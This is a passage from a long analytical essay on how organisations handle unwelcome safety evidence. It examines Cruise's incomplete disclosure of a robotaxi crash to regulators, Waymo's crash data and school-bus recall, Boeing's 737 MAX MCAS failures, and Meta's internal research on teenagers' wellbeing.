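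Wood presented the video from home over a poor internet connection. The video froze or went blank, and at one point he paused it to answer questions and did not restart it. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. One of the company's lawyers told a colleague afterwards that the video had cut out before the car moved again, and that he expected questions once NHTSA received the full version, which Cruise sent that afternoon.

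The DMV said the video Cruise showed it ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise staff at the meeting thought they had played the whole video, but one agreed with the DMV, and a forensic search of Wood's computer did not settle the question. Two interviewees had heard that someone at the meeting expressed relief afterwards. According to one, the person said they were "kind of lucky they didn't ask".

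At the afternoon briefing the video played properly. City officials noticed the second movement, asked to see it again, and asked whether the woman was under the car. Cruise staff said she was. Two of the four Cruise employees present had never seen the full video. One recalled thinking, "what the hell, why is the car moving again".

Cruise also left the dragging out of the written report it had to send NHTSA within a day of the crash. A paralegal who said he did not know about the dragging wrote the first draft. The draft went to two lawyers and a communications director for approval, and one of those lawyers had discussed the dragging that morning. The ten-day report left it out too. Cruise described the dragging only in the 30-day report, after GM had urged it to.

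The DMV suspended Cruise's permit on 24 October, partly because the company had not disclosed the dragging.

### Identity, tactics and poor coordination

Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence so far "does not establish" that anyone intended to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgement, lack of coordination, an "us versus them" mentality towards regulators and a basic misunderstanding of the company's obligations to them. Some of these explanations are structural, but the "us versus them" mentality sounds more like a response to a social identity threat. The four questions set out at the start help to separate the two kinds of explanation.

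By early morning there was strong evidence that the car had dragged the woman, and the people who saw it accepted it. Nobody argued that she had moved by herself or that the video was misleading. If identity-protective reasoning affected people at Cruise, it affected how much they thought the dragging mattered or how much they blamed the car.

Cruise employees' private messages are mixed evidence of whether they recognised the car's fault. The deputy general counsel's remark shows that at least one senior lawyer understood the problem and still went along with a presentation that did not mention it. That looks more like tactics, legal caution or in-group defence than a failure to see the facts. But on 12 October, after NHTSA said it was opening an investigation, an employee told colleagues it was "difficult to believe that they could find fault with our reaction". By then Cruise's engineers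 had charted the second movement in detail. Staff preparing to meet NHTSA the next day planned to say they were "a little confused" and to question the agency's motives. People who knew they had hidden a serious fault would have had little reason to sound puzzled in private. These messages are the best evidence that some employees sincerely thought the car had behaved well enough.

The leaders' decision to keep the cars running raises a similar problem. At midday on 3 October, engineers and safety staff asked whether Cruise should ground the fleet until they had a fix. Chief executive Kyle Vogt and the chief operating officer decided that the data did not justify grounding it, given the cars' overall safety record. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case".

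Cruise cars had driven more than five million miles, and this was the first time one had injured a pedestrian. That record supported the view that such crashes were rare, but it provided almost no evidence about what a car would do after hitting someone. The cars had almost never been in that position, so their record would have been much the same with or without this fault. Vogt may have been thinking only about how often the fault would matter, which is a reasonable thing to consider. But someone who is proud of a good general record can easily make the mistake of using it to dismiss a specific fault.

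Vogt was proud of the project. On the day of the suspension, he made what he called a personal appeal to the head of the DMV, saying that he had been committed to improving driver safety since he was 13. He also asked whether it was right to suspend a permit over a "human led accident". His words show that his career, his moral purpose and the company's reputation were closely connected, but they do not prove that his identity distorted his judgement, because he also had a business to save.

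GM is a partial comparison because its people had similar financial interests but less personal attachment. GM owned most of Cruise and stood to lose a great deal of money, yet it pressed for the 30-day report to include the dragging. Cruise's managing counsel thought this was unnecessary because a forthcoming recall notice would cover it. GM's position fits the idea that people further from the technology could more easily see what regulators needed to know. But the DMV had already suspended the permit by then, so disclosure had become the safer course for everyone. GM's lawyers may also have had more experience with regulators.

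Poor coordination, rather than identity, explains some of the silence. The vice-president who led the government briefings said that she had not known about the dragging before her first meeting. More than 200 people passed through the virtual "war room" overnight, and nobody was clearly in charge of what officials should be told. Poor coordination does not explain Wood's silence, because he had told his colleagues about the car's movement at 3:45 a.m. and presented the video at every briefing. He may have thought that showing the video was enough, or that the lawyers in the meeting were responsible for explaining the facts. His silence, like much else at Cruise, is consistent with identity-protective reasoning but can also be explained without it.

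### How far to trust a report that Cruise paid for

Quinn Emanuel's clients were Cruise and GM, which both had reasons to prefer a finding of incompetence to one of deceit. The firm did not interview any regulators, and some employees and contractors were unavailable, including people Cruise had laid off. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, also points out that the lawyers quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but included nothing about GM's.

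Quinn Emanuel's finding about intent covers only regulators. Smith's strongest criticism is that Cruise also gave the public a false picture through the press, in the end deliberately. Quinn Emanuel's own evidence supports him. The "complete stop" statement was an honest mistake when staff drafted it, but some of those still using it after the morning meetings knew it was wrong.

The report is more reliable where it embarrasses the people who paid for it. The lawyers had little reason to invent the remark about being lucky or the notes calling the movement the biggest issue. Their judgement about intent deserves more caution, although they gave a reasonable argument for it. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video within hours and played it to city officials the same day, which it would have been unlikely to do if it wanted to keep the dragging secret.

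In November 2024, Cruise admitted to a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. The company agreed to pay $500,000 and accept three years of conditions in return for a deferred prosecution, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California (*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). The admission is hard to reconcile with the more charitable reading of the law firm's findings. However, the charge concerned the written report rather than the briefings, and a company may admit to a charge to avoid a trial. The admission also doesn't establish what any particular employee intended.

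NHTSA separately fined Cruise $1.5 million, according to KSFO, a San Francisco radio station. Eleven employees involved in the briefings left Cruise, which also cut 24% of its workforce. In December 2024, GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand it.

### Waymo's safety record

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, is harder to judge because its engineers have good reasons to defend their cars. In 2025, its researchers compared crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles, driven through that January, with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. They reported 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injuries.

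Waymo's own staff produced these figures, and they had to estimate how many human crashes go unreported. The mileage was also too small to support firm conclusions about deaths. American drivers are involved in a little over one death per 100 million miles, so fewer than one would be expected if an average driver covered the same distance as Waymo. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of automated vehicles, has often made this objection. Critics can also question the comparison with the average driver, since that average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. But robotaxis may replace some of those people's trips.

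None of these objections makes it likely that Waymo's cars are as dangerous as human drivers. A Waymo engineer who hears about a single crash and suspects the story is misleading may therefore be reasoning well. Like the robot engineer, she has seen years of good results, so her greater confidence is not in itself a sign of bias.

### Waymo and school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating Waymo after a video from Atlanta showed one of its cars driving around a stopped bus. St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo…* that schools recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta.

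Waymo acknowledged a software problem that could make a car slow down or stop for a school bus and then drive past it. It told NHTSA that it had updated all the affected cars by 17 November 2025, and it filed a formal recall on 10 December. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles (Wilson, 2026, *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*). Waymo reported no collisions in its recall filing, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix…*.

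On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether a recall had solved the problem of school-bus safety violations. The agency said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after the software fix (Reuters, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citations since March. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the total number of incidents is not public and that opening a query is not a finding against the company.

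If NHTSA's account is right, the update did not eliminate the problem, but it may have reduced it. For example, if Waymo's cars had illegally passed 8 buses in 10,000 encounters before the update and 12 in 60,000 afterwards, most of the violations would have come after the update, but the rate would have fallen from 8 to 2 per 10,000. People may also have reported more incidents once they knew that NHTSA was investigating.

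Waymo's reply is weak evidence too. A car gets a citation only if a camera or an officer catches it and someone pursues the case, and few school buses run during the summer holidays. The absence of citations since March could mean that a later change worked, or that officials noticed fewer violations. Waymo could help settle the matter by publishing how often its cars met stopped school buses, and how often they passed them illegally, before and after each update.

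The company's crash record cannot show whether the update worked. If the cars passed buses without hitting anyone, their crash rate would be nearly the same either way, so the likelihood ratio is again close to 1. An engineer who answers a question about school buses by pointing out that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do would be making what Bandura called an advantageous comparison. The comparison may well be true, and it is relevant to whether the cars should be on the road at all, but it does not show whether they now stop for school buses.

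Critics can make the opposite mistake. Someone who dislikes robotaxis might dismiss crash data from tens of millions of miles as company propaganda, yet accept a count of violations with no total or rate. There is also not yet good evidence of identity-protective reasoning among Waymo's engineers. The company acknowledged a fault and tried to fix it, and nobody outside has seen internal messages like those Cruise's lawyers published. Such messages from Waymo would show whether its engineers doubted the update before NHTSA did, and whether they had checked a reassuring result as carefully as they would have a bad one.

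## Boeing and the 737 MAX

Investigators did obtain internal messages of this kind for the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these airliners crashed, Lion Air flight 610 in Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS pushed the nose down because of a false reading from one sensor. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, decided within about a week of the first crash that Boeing would have to redesign the software, but airlines kept flying the aircraft.

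Much of what outsiders know about those months comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after collecting about 600,000 pages of records. Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* notes that the committee's Republicans called the report "partisan". The emails and test results quoted in the report are better evidence than the staff's opinions of Boeing's motives.

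### What the software did

The MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, which made its nose tend to rise further when it was already pointing steeply upwards. Boeing added software called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to counter this. A small sensor on each side of the nose measures the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the measured angle was too high while a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps in, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, a movable surface on the tail, to push the nose down.

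MCAS could move the stabiliser for about ten seconds at a time. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor still showed a high angle, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds after they released the switches. To stop it permanently, they had to use two other switches that cut electrical power to the stabiliser's motor.

The aircraft had two sensors, but MCAS acted on only one. Boeing could justify this because it had classified an unwanted MCAS movement as a "major" hazard, which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic" and has less demanding design requirements. The classification depended on Boeing's assumptions that pilots would notice the movement, counter it immediately and, if it continued, follow an existing checklist for a runaway stabiliser. FAA guidance allowed these assumptions, and Boeing used them for all its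 models, according to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019).

Boeing had tested pilots' reactions in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, but had not simulated the other effects of a faulty sensor. On the Lion Air and Ethiopian flights, a faulty sensor also set off the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn that the wings are about to lose lift, and produced warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alarms would affect pilots' responses.

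Boeing also had a test result that should have made it doubt its assumptions. In a simulator in 2012, one of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS movement and called the result "catastrophic". In its guidance, the FAA assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Boeing recorded the result in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the House committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA or airlines. Boeing replied that it had not been required to tell them.

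In March 2016, Boeing's managers approved a redesign that let MCAS work at lower speeds and move the stabiliser further. Pilots tested the new version in a simulator for Boeing, which kept the "major" classification but did not redo its analysis of what would happen if parts failed. Hours after the approval, Boeing asked the FAA to let it leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The House committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

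### Engineers who raised the problem

Several Boeing employees asked the right questions before the MAX entered service. In 2015, one asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after a test flight on which MCAS had worked against the pilot, an employee asked what would happen if the sensor gave a false reading. A colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately.

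Another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety problem. A colleague didn't think so, "other then (sic) the pilot could fight the MCAS input" and gradually end up with the stabiliser badly out of position. This is close to what happened in the Lion Air crash. But a repeated movement was no worse than a single one if pilots could be relied on to use the cut-off switches, as Boeing argued after the crash. The colleague may have reasoned correctly from an assumption about pilots that nobody had tested properly.

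Some of the people who knew about these problems were supposed to represent the FAA. Under delegated certification, the agency authorises selected Boeing employees to check on its behalf that designs meet its rules. Boeing continues to pay these representatives. At least four of them knew about the ten-second test result, and the House committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. The representative who asked in 2016 about false readings did not report the concern to the agency.

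In November 2016, Boeing surveyed its delegated staff, and more than 520 people took part. Of the representatives who responded, 39% said they had experienced undue pressure, most of them more than once, and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, later emphasised that 97% understood how to report such pressure, but people may know how to report it and still be afraid to.

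The survey supports a structural explanation for the representatives' silence, because respondents named heavy workloads, tight schedules and their dual role as sources of pressure. But it covered delegated staff in general, so it does not show how much pressure was on those who knew about MCAS. Some of those who knew may have said nothing because they accepted their colleagues' reassurances.

Managers overruled other warnings for reasons they stated openly. In 2013, an engineer proposed adding a computed airspeed that pilots could compare with the measured one. Managers rejected the proposal because of its cost and because it might have required more pilot training. In June 2018, Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory in Renton, Washington, wrote that he was hesitant to put his family on a Boeing aircraft. He was concerned that exhausted workers and a rushed schedule would lead to defects.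 When he suggested pausing production, as the military would, the head of the 737 programme allegedly replied, "The military is not a profit-making organization."

Boeing increased production instead. There is no evidence that the production problems Pierson described contributed to either crash, so Boeing's response to his warning shows how managers treated bad news rather than what they knew about MCAS.

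### The cost of training

Boeing had promised airlines that pilots who flew the previous 737 would not need simulator training for the MAX. Its contract with Southwest Airlines required a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA insisted on such training. Southwest had ordered 200 and could buy another 191, so a training requirement could have cost Boeing at least $200 million, or almost $400 million if Southwest bought them all.

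This commitment affected how staff described MCAS. According to notes from a 2013 meeting, calling it a new function could have "a greater certification and training impact", so staff planned to present it as an addition to an existing system. In 2017, the chief technical pilot, whose team handled training requirements, persuaded a foreign airline not to use simulator training. He later boasted to a colleague that he had saved the company "a sick amount of $$$$".

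These messages show a financial motive more clearly than the Cruise records do. Pride may also have been a motive, since the technical pilots had won a company award in 2016 for developing the cheaper training.

### Between the crashes

The day before Lion Air flight 610 crashed, a mechanic fitted the aircraft with a refurbished sensor that read about 20 degrees too high. Investigators soon learned from the flight recorder that the sensor had been wrong. On 6 November, Boeing sent pilots a bulletin explaining that a false reading could cause repeated nose-down movements and directing them to the existing runaway-stabiliser checklist. The bulletin described what MCAS did without naming the system. The FAA issued a similar emergency directive the next day, after removing a reference to MCAS from the draft.

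Stephen Dickson, who later led the FAA, said officials had feared an unfamiliar name would distract pilots in an emergency. That is a plausible reason for leaving a name out of a checklist, but a weaker one for not explaining the system to pilots on the ground. Mica Endsley, an expert on how people use complex machines, told Congress that pilots needed to understand MCAS and practise responding to it, and that its warning signs differed from those of an ordinary runaway stabiliser.

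After airlines asked for more information, Boeing described MCAS to them on 10 November. Most MAX pilots had not known it existed. Boeing also revealed that an alert meant to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work on more than 80% of the aircraft. The company had known this since August 2017 and had planned to wait until 2020 to fix it.

On 27 November, Boeing officials met the union that represents American Airlines pilots. One official called MCAS "a little bit of software" and denied that a single fault could make it fail, arguing that the trained pilot was part of the system. The officials were nevertheless planning to change MCAS to activate only once, and one thought a fix might take about six weeks. A union official objected that the Lion Air pilots had not known the system was on the aircraft.

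In a presentation to the FAA on 17 December, Boeing acknowledged that its engineers had identified a false reading from one sensor as a possible failure but had not analysed it, "per Engineering judgment". It also acknowledged that they had not updated their failure analysis after the 2016 redesign. Boeing concluded that none of this had broken the rules, and a draft FAA review reached the same conclusion in February 2019. Both may have been right, but complying with the rules did not establish that the aircraft was safe. In January, Boeing had also proposed that pilots learn about MCAS only by reading about it.

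On 14 February, Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, briefed two senior members of the House committee. The members said the FAA mainly blamed the pilots and called the crash a "one-off". Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed less than a month later. The FAA grounded the MAX three days after that crash, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

### The estimate of fifteen crashes

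In December 2018, FAA analysts estimated the danger of leaving MCAS unchanged. Assuming that one pilot in a hundred would respond wrongly to an unwanted movement, they predicted more than 15 further fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths during the fleet's 30-year life, even after the emergency directive.

They need not have expected another crash before the software fix, which the FAA expected by July 2019. The estimate assumed an eventual fleet of 4,800 aircraft. Fifteen crashes spread evenly over 4,800 aircraft and 30 years would be one crash for every 9,600 years of flying by a single aircraft. By March 2019, Boeing had delivered only 387 aircraft. If that many had flown from December to July, the chance of a crash would have been roughly 1 in 40. An official could have accepted the estimate and still decided to wait, although a 1-in-40 chance of losing another full airliner is a large risk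 to take knowingly.

The estimate depended heavily on the assumption about pilots. If one in ten would respond wrongly, the chance of another crash before July would rise to more than one in five. The FAA already had some evidence that the true figure was higher than one in a hundred. Two crews had encountered the fault, on consecutive flights of the same Lion Air aircraft, and the second had crashed. The chance of seeing one failure in two encounters is about 2% if one crew in a hundred fails and 50% if half do, a likelihood ratio of 25 in favour of the higher failure rate.

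The evidence was strong enough to justify testing ordinary airline pilots, with all the alarms sounding, before relying on them to prevent another crash, even though two flights are a small sample. Other crews might have dealt with the fault without reporting it, and the directive should have made later crews better prepared. Boeing's ten-second result was another reason to run such tests, but there is no sign that the FAA analysts had it.

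Senior officials may not have known much about the estimate either. Bahrami told the House committee in December 2019 that he was not familiar with its details, and the FAA did not say which of its leaders had known about it. While the MAX was still flying, the agency said it did not have the data to ground it. Officials required less evidence to blame the crew, which they were willing to do while the Indonesian investigation was still under way.

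### The case for crew error

Boeing and the FAA had real grounds for looking at the pilots and the airline. Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors in their final report. According to Molloy's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019), they concluded that Boeing's design started the chain of events but would not have caused the disaster alone. Creedy's *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* (2019) reports that pilot errors were among the factors. The South China Morning Post's *Indonesia’s Lion Air crash report calls for redesign of Boeing 737 MAX* (2019) reports that Lion Air should have grounded the aircraft after faults on earlier flights, and that 31 pages were missing from its October maintenance logs.

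The best evidence for crew error is that one crew survived.

| Flight | How the crew responded | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, 28 October 2018 | Countered several nose-down movements, then cut power to the stabiliser's motor with advice from a third pilot in the cockpit | Landed safely |
| Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | Countered more than 20 movements over six minutes, but did not fully counter the last few | Crashed |
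| Ethiopian Airlines 302, 10 March 2019 | Partly countered the first movement, cut the power after the second, then apparently restored it | MCAS activated again and the aircraft crashed |

The checklist could therefore work, but the captain of the first flight did not report the stabiliser problem or his use of the cut-off switches, so the next crew lacked important information. Ethiopian investigators blamed MCAS for the second crash in their final report, published in 2022. American investigators agreed that MCAS was a cause but objected that the crew could have recovered by following the procedures then in force.

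The pilots' actions do not fully explain the crashes. The crew that survived had an extra person to work out what was happening, and Boeing's safety analysis had not required one. The captains of the two flights that crashed had each flown Boeing 737s for more than 5,000 hours. The Ethiopian crew used the switches that Boeing had recommended, but the aircraft was already so far out of balance that they had to keep pulling on the controls to hold the nose up.

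The NTSB pointed out that designers are supposed to limit the consequences of human error. None of the three crews behaved as Boeing had assumed, and even the crew that landed safely did not use the checklist immediately. The NTSB also said it had compared Boeing's assumptions with the crews' experience but had not analysed the pilots' actions, so its findings do not show that the pilots made no mistakes.

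Koenig and Krisher reported in *Safety board* (September 2019) that Boeing still argued pilots should have been able to diagnose the problem quickly and follow a long-standing procedure. The pilots risked becoming a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for the software's failure. Even if an airline had disciplined or retrained one crew, another would still have faced the same false reading and repeated movements. Indonesian investigators found that nobody had told the pilots how to respond quickly when MCAS malfunctioned, according to the Associated Press' *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* (2019).

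Pilots also had a professional identity to protect. The union president who told Congress that it was disrespectful to vilify foreign pilots represented 15,000 pilots. But his strongest point, that Boeing had withheld information pilots needed, was true regardless of his loyalty to his profession.

### Did identity affect the decisions?

Boeing's employees did not seriously dispute that MCAS had activated. Within eight days of the Lion Air crash they had told pilots about the false sensor readings and repeated nose-down movements, and within a month they were discussing a redesign. As at Cruise, any identity-protective reasoning would have affected how dangerous they thought the fault was and how much they blamed others.

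The redesign suggests that some of Boeing's emphasis on the crew was in-group defence or legal caution. But engineers can consider a system acceptable and still want to improve it. In the meeting with the union, a Boeing official said the only thing worse than the Lion Air crash would be another crash. If he meant it, he probably trusted the pilots and the checklist to prevent a second one.

Divided information explains part of that trust. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, told the House committee that when he approved the 2016 redesign he did not know that MCAS used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond. He said he had relied on his engineers. Someone who lacked these three facts could honestly conclude that MCAS was a minor addition. His account also protects his reputation, but the FAA approvals show a similar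 pattern, with different officials knowing different facts about MCAS.

Bahrami is a useful comparison because he had not built or approved MCAS, and the FAA earned nothing from sales of the aircraft. He worked for an industry association during most of the MAX's certification and returned to the FAA four months after it ended. Yet when committee staff asked whether the single sensor, the redesign and the broken alert had raised serious red flags for him, he said they had not, because the cockpit's design relied on pilots to intervene.

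If someone with no personal record to defend reached the same conclusion as Boeing, people could reach it without pride in having built the system. Bahrami's answer fits better with a shared professional outlook in which pilots are the normal backup for a machine, much as shuttle engineers came to treat damaged O-rings as normal. However, he led the safety staff of the agency that had certified the MAX and had spent his career among manufacturers and regulators, so he might have wanted to protect either group's reputation.

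The cost of training explains more of what happened before the first crash than identity does. It explains why staff described MCAS as they did, and why Boeing rejected the airspeed system and resisted simulator training. The people involved often gave this reason in writing. After the crash, Boeing had further financial and legal reasons to defend its design, since grounding the MAX would stop deliveries and admitting a fault could help people suing the company. Identity may have made the engineers' assumption about pilots harder to give up, but the published messages do not show its effect separately from that of other motives.

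### The door plug and the prosecution

Boeing reacted differently to its next serious accident. On 5 January 2024, a door plug, the panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. Workers at the Renton factory had opened the plug during a repair and had not replaced the four bolts that held it in place. Within days, Boeing's chief executive, David Calhoun, told staff that the company had to acknowledge its mistake.

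Boeing's experience with MCAS may have made its leaders more candid. They also had less choice, because no pilot's reaction could explain the missing bolts. Their quick admission is therefore weak evidence that the company had become better at accepting unwelcome findings.

In February 2024, an expert panel that Congress had ordered after the MAX crashes reported a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior managers and other employees over safety culture. It also found that some staff doubted they could report problems without retaliation. Boeing had reorganised its delegated certification unit to make interference by managers less likely, but the panel thought retaliation was still possible. Similarly, in the 2016 survey, far more people knew how to report pressure than felt safe doing so.

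In June 2025, US investigators blamed the door-plug accident on Boeing's failure to give factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. They also criticised the FAA's supervision. Workers had not recorded removing the plug, so those who finished the aircraft had no record showing that the bolts needed checking. Pierson had warned about the same factory in 2018, but following his advice might not have prevented this mistake.

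The FAA limited production of the MAX after the accident. In September 2025, it let Boeing's delegated staff resume issuing some of the certificates that clear individual aircraft to fly, and the next month it raised the production limit from 38 to 42 a month. These decisions show that the regulator had regained some confidence in Boeing, but not whether Boeing would now be more willing to listen to an engineer with an unwelcome test result.

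The criminal case concerned what Boeing had told the FAA about MCAS. In January 2021, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the agency, and it agreed to pay $2.5 billion, mostly to airlines, in return for deferred prosecution. A jury acquitted the former chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, in 2022. In 2024, prosecutors said that Boeing had broken the agreement. The company agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the plea deal. The Justice Department then made a new agreement that avoided a conviction, and the judge dismissed the case in November 2025. A trial of the company might have shown more about what its senior managers knew and believed between the two crashes.

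## Meta and its research on teenagers

When people at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, doubted evidence that its apps harmed teenagers, they may have honestly disagreed with it. That explanation is more plausible than it was at Boeing, where nobody disputed that two aircraft had crashed. Showing that an app has made a teenager depressed is much harder, because teenagers become depressed for many reasons and scientists disagree about how much social media adds to the risk.

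Three groups at Meta, which was called Facebook until October 2021, dealt with the evidence about teenagers. Researchers surveyed users, and some researchers bluntly reported harm. Managers decided whether to continue the research and whether to change the apps. Spokespeople answered the press, and their statements are poor evidence of what the researchers or managers believed.

### The surveys that Frances Haugen disclosed

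Frances Haugen, a product manager, copied thousands of internal documents before she left Facebook in 2021. She gave them to journalists and federal officials, partly under whistleblower protection laws, and The Wall Street Journal (2021) reported on the Instagram research that September. Researchers had written on a 2019 slide, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." The figure referred only to girls who said they already had such issues.

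Another set of slides, which Facebook (2019) circulated internally that October, covered teenagers' mental health more broadly. The researchers talked to 40 teenagers, chosen because they had had bad experiences, and surveyed a larger group of Instagram users in the United States and Britain. After the leak, the company published the slides with its comments on each one.

The most alarming slide concerned suicidal thoughts that teenagers felt had started on Instagram, with figures of 6% for the United States and 13% for Britain. According to the company's comments, these percentages were calculated only among teenagers who had had at least one of the listed problems in the past month and said that at least one had started on Instagram. Of all the teenagers surveyed, 16, or about 1%, reported such thoughts.

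The company was right that 6% and 13% were not estimates for teenagers in general. But 1% is not obviously reassuring for an app with millions of teenage users, since 1% of ten million is 100,000. The survey could not support the 1% estimate either, because the researchers contacted only users with up-to-date email addresses and did not choose them at random.

Facebook made other reasonable objections. The researchers had asked teenagers what they thought Instagram did to them, which is different from measuring its effects. They had not surveyed teenagers who didn't use Instagram. Teenagers who were unhappy with their lives blamed Instagram more, but they also reported worse experiences elsewhere, so unhappiness may have affected all their answers. Some charts left out people who had never had the experience in question, which made the percentages larger.

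One test for bias in these comments is whether the company applied the same objections to favourable findings. On more than a dozen slides, it warned that the research could not show what Instagram caused. Yet it suggested that one negative headline could have stressed positive or neutral effects, because teenagers who thought Instagram made them feel better or no different outnumbered those who thought it made them feel worse. It also saw "a fair amount of perceived positive impact" in teenagers' ratings of some possible company messages. These favourable answers came from the same survey and had the same weaknesses.

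This difference in treatment is small. The company usually described the good results as perceptions too, and it called one unfavourable slide "fairly accurate". It also wrote the comments for publication during a scandal, so they are better evidence of in-group defence than of what its staff privately believed.

The company had found the research good enough to help it choose new features. That may be consistent with saying that the research proved little about harm. A team can sensibly try out a cheap feature based on 40 conversations, but it would need much more evidence to conclude that Instagram causes depression.

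Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told The Wall Street Journal, "For me, this isn't dirty laundry. I'm actually very proud of this research." He also accepted that some features could harm some young users, and said the problems were hard to fix. Unwelcome research can support the professional identity of a manager who takes pride in asking difficult questions, but such a manager can be proud of the research without acting on it.

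### Arturo Béjar's survey of bad experiences

Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Facebook, returned as a consultant in 2019 to work on users' well-being at Instagram. He became the best-known advocate of a survey that asked users about their bad experiences. Instagram ran the survey in the summer of 2021, and the results became public as a court exhibit in January 2024 (Instagram, 2024).

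The researchers asked each person about five problems, chosen at random from a list of 22. Just over half of respondents (51.6%) said that at least one of the five had happened to them in the previous seven days. This figure is easy to misread, because the list included seeing too many adverts and having the app freeze as well as bullying and unwanted sexual advances. Each person was asked about only five problems, though, so the share who had experienced any of the 22 must have been higher.

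The results for particular problems are more useful. Among 13- to 15-year-olds, 27.4% of girls and 14.6% of boys said that other people's posts had made them feel worse about themselves in the past week. Boys of that age were more likely than girls to report being bullied (14.4% against 8.6%). Younger users generally reported more problems than older ones. However, the researchers knew the ages of only the 67.5% of respondents who finished the survey, who may have differed from the rest.

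The researchers also used the survey to test some of Instagram's attempts to help with the problems its teams were working on. They compared ordinary users with a "holdout" group, from whom Instagram had withheld recent changes, and planned a sample large enough to detect differences of one percentage point. Ordinary users reported seeing less disturbing violence and having less trouble posting, but were more worried about their data. The researchers reported no other reliable differences. This suggests that half a year's work had done little for most of these problems, although some changes may need longer to take effect.

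In October 2021, Béjar wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, and other senior managers that the company's usual measures missed much of what teenagers experienced. Meta's public reports use prevalence, the share of all views that are of content breaking its rules. Suppose that one view in 2,000 is of a bullying post, and that a teenager sees 300 posts a day, or 2,100 a week. On average, about one of those 2,100 will be bullying, and if such posts are spread at random, she has about a 65% chance of seeing at least one. A manager who said that only 0.05% of views involved bullying and a researcher who said that most teenagers saw some every week would then both be telling the truth.

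A manager who had always worked with the first figure might sincerely think that bullying was rare. That is harder to believe of a manager who had seen both figures and kept using only the reassuring one. Béjar's letter matters here because it gave the executives who received it a specific explanation of what their measure missed, though it does not show how they weighed that explanation.

Béjar had a personal as well as a professional reason to be concerned. The Irish Times' *Ex-Meta staffer testifies daughter, 14, was prey on Instagram* (2026) describes his testimony about his own child. Her experience may have led him to notice problems his colleagues overlooked, or to think those problems were more common than they were. The survey is useful partly because it does not depend on his judgement.

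### Project Mercury

Such surveys cannot show whether people would feel better if they stopped using an app. In 2020, Meta's researchers worked with the survey firm Nielsen on an experiment called Project Mercury, in which people stopped using Facebook. Lawyers for American school districts described the experiment in a court filing in November 2025. According to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), people who stopped for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison.

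The filing alleges that Meta then ended the project and internally blamed the result on the "existing media narrative" about the company. One researcher allegedly disagreed, writing, "The Nielsen study does show causal impact on social comparison," and adding an unhappy face. Another employee compared keeping the findings quiet to the tobacco industry "doing research and knowing cigs were bad".

These messages count against the idea that Meta's employees collectively denied the evidence to protect the company. The researchers worked for the same company as the managers, and many probably owned its shares, yet some accepted a finding that made it look bad. But their professional identity may have depended more on doing good research than on Facebook being harmless. A researcher who had helped design the experiment also had a reason to think it valid.

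Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company had stopped the study because its method was flawed. In a fuller explanation quoted by Legal Reader, he said Mercury was a pilot to see whether the researchers could overcome "expectation effects", and that they could not. People who have read that Facebook is bad for them may expect to feel better without it and report that they do. Researchers can control for such expectations in a drug trial by giving some participants a placebo, but there is no equivalent for a week without Facebook.

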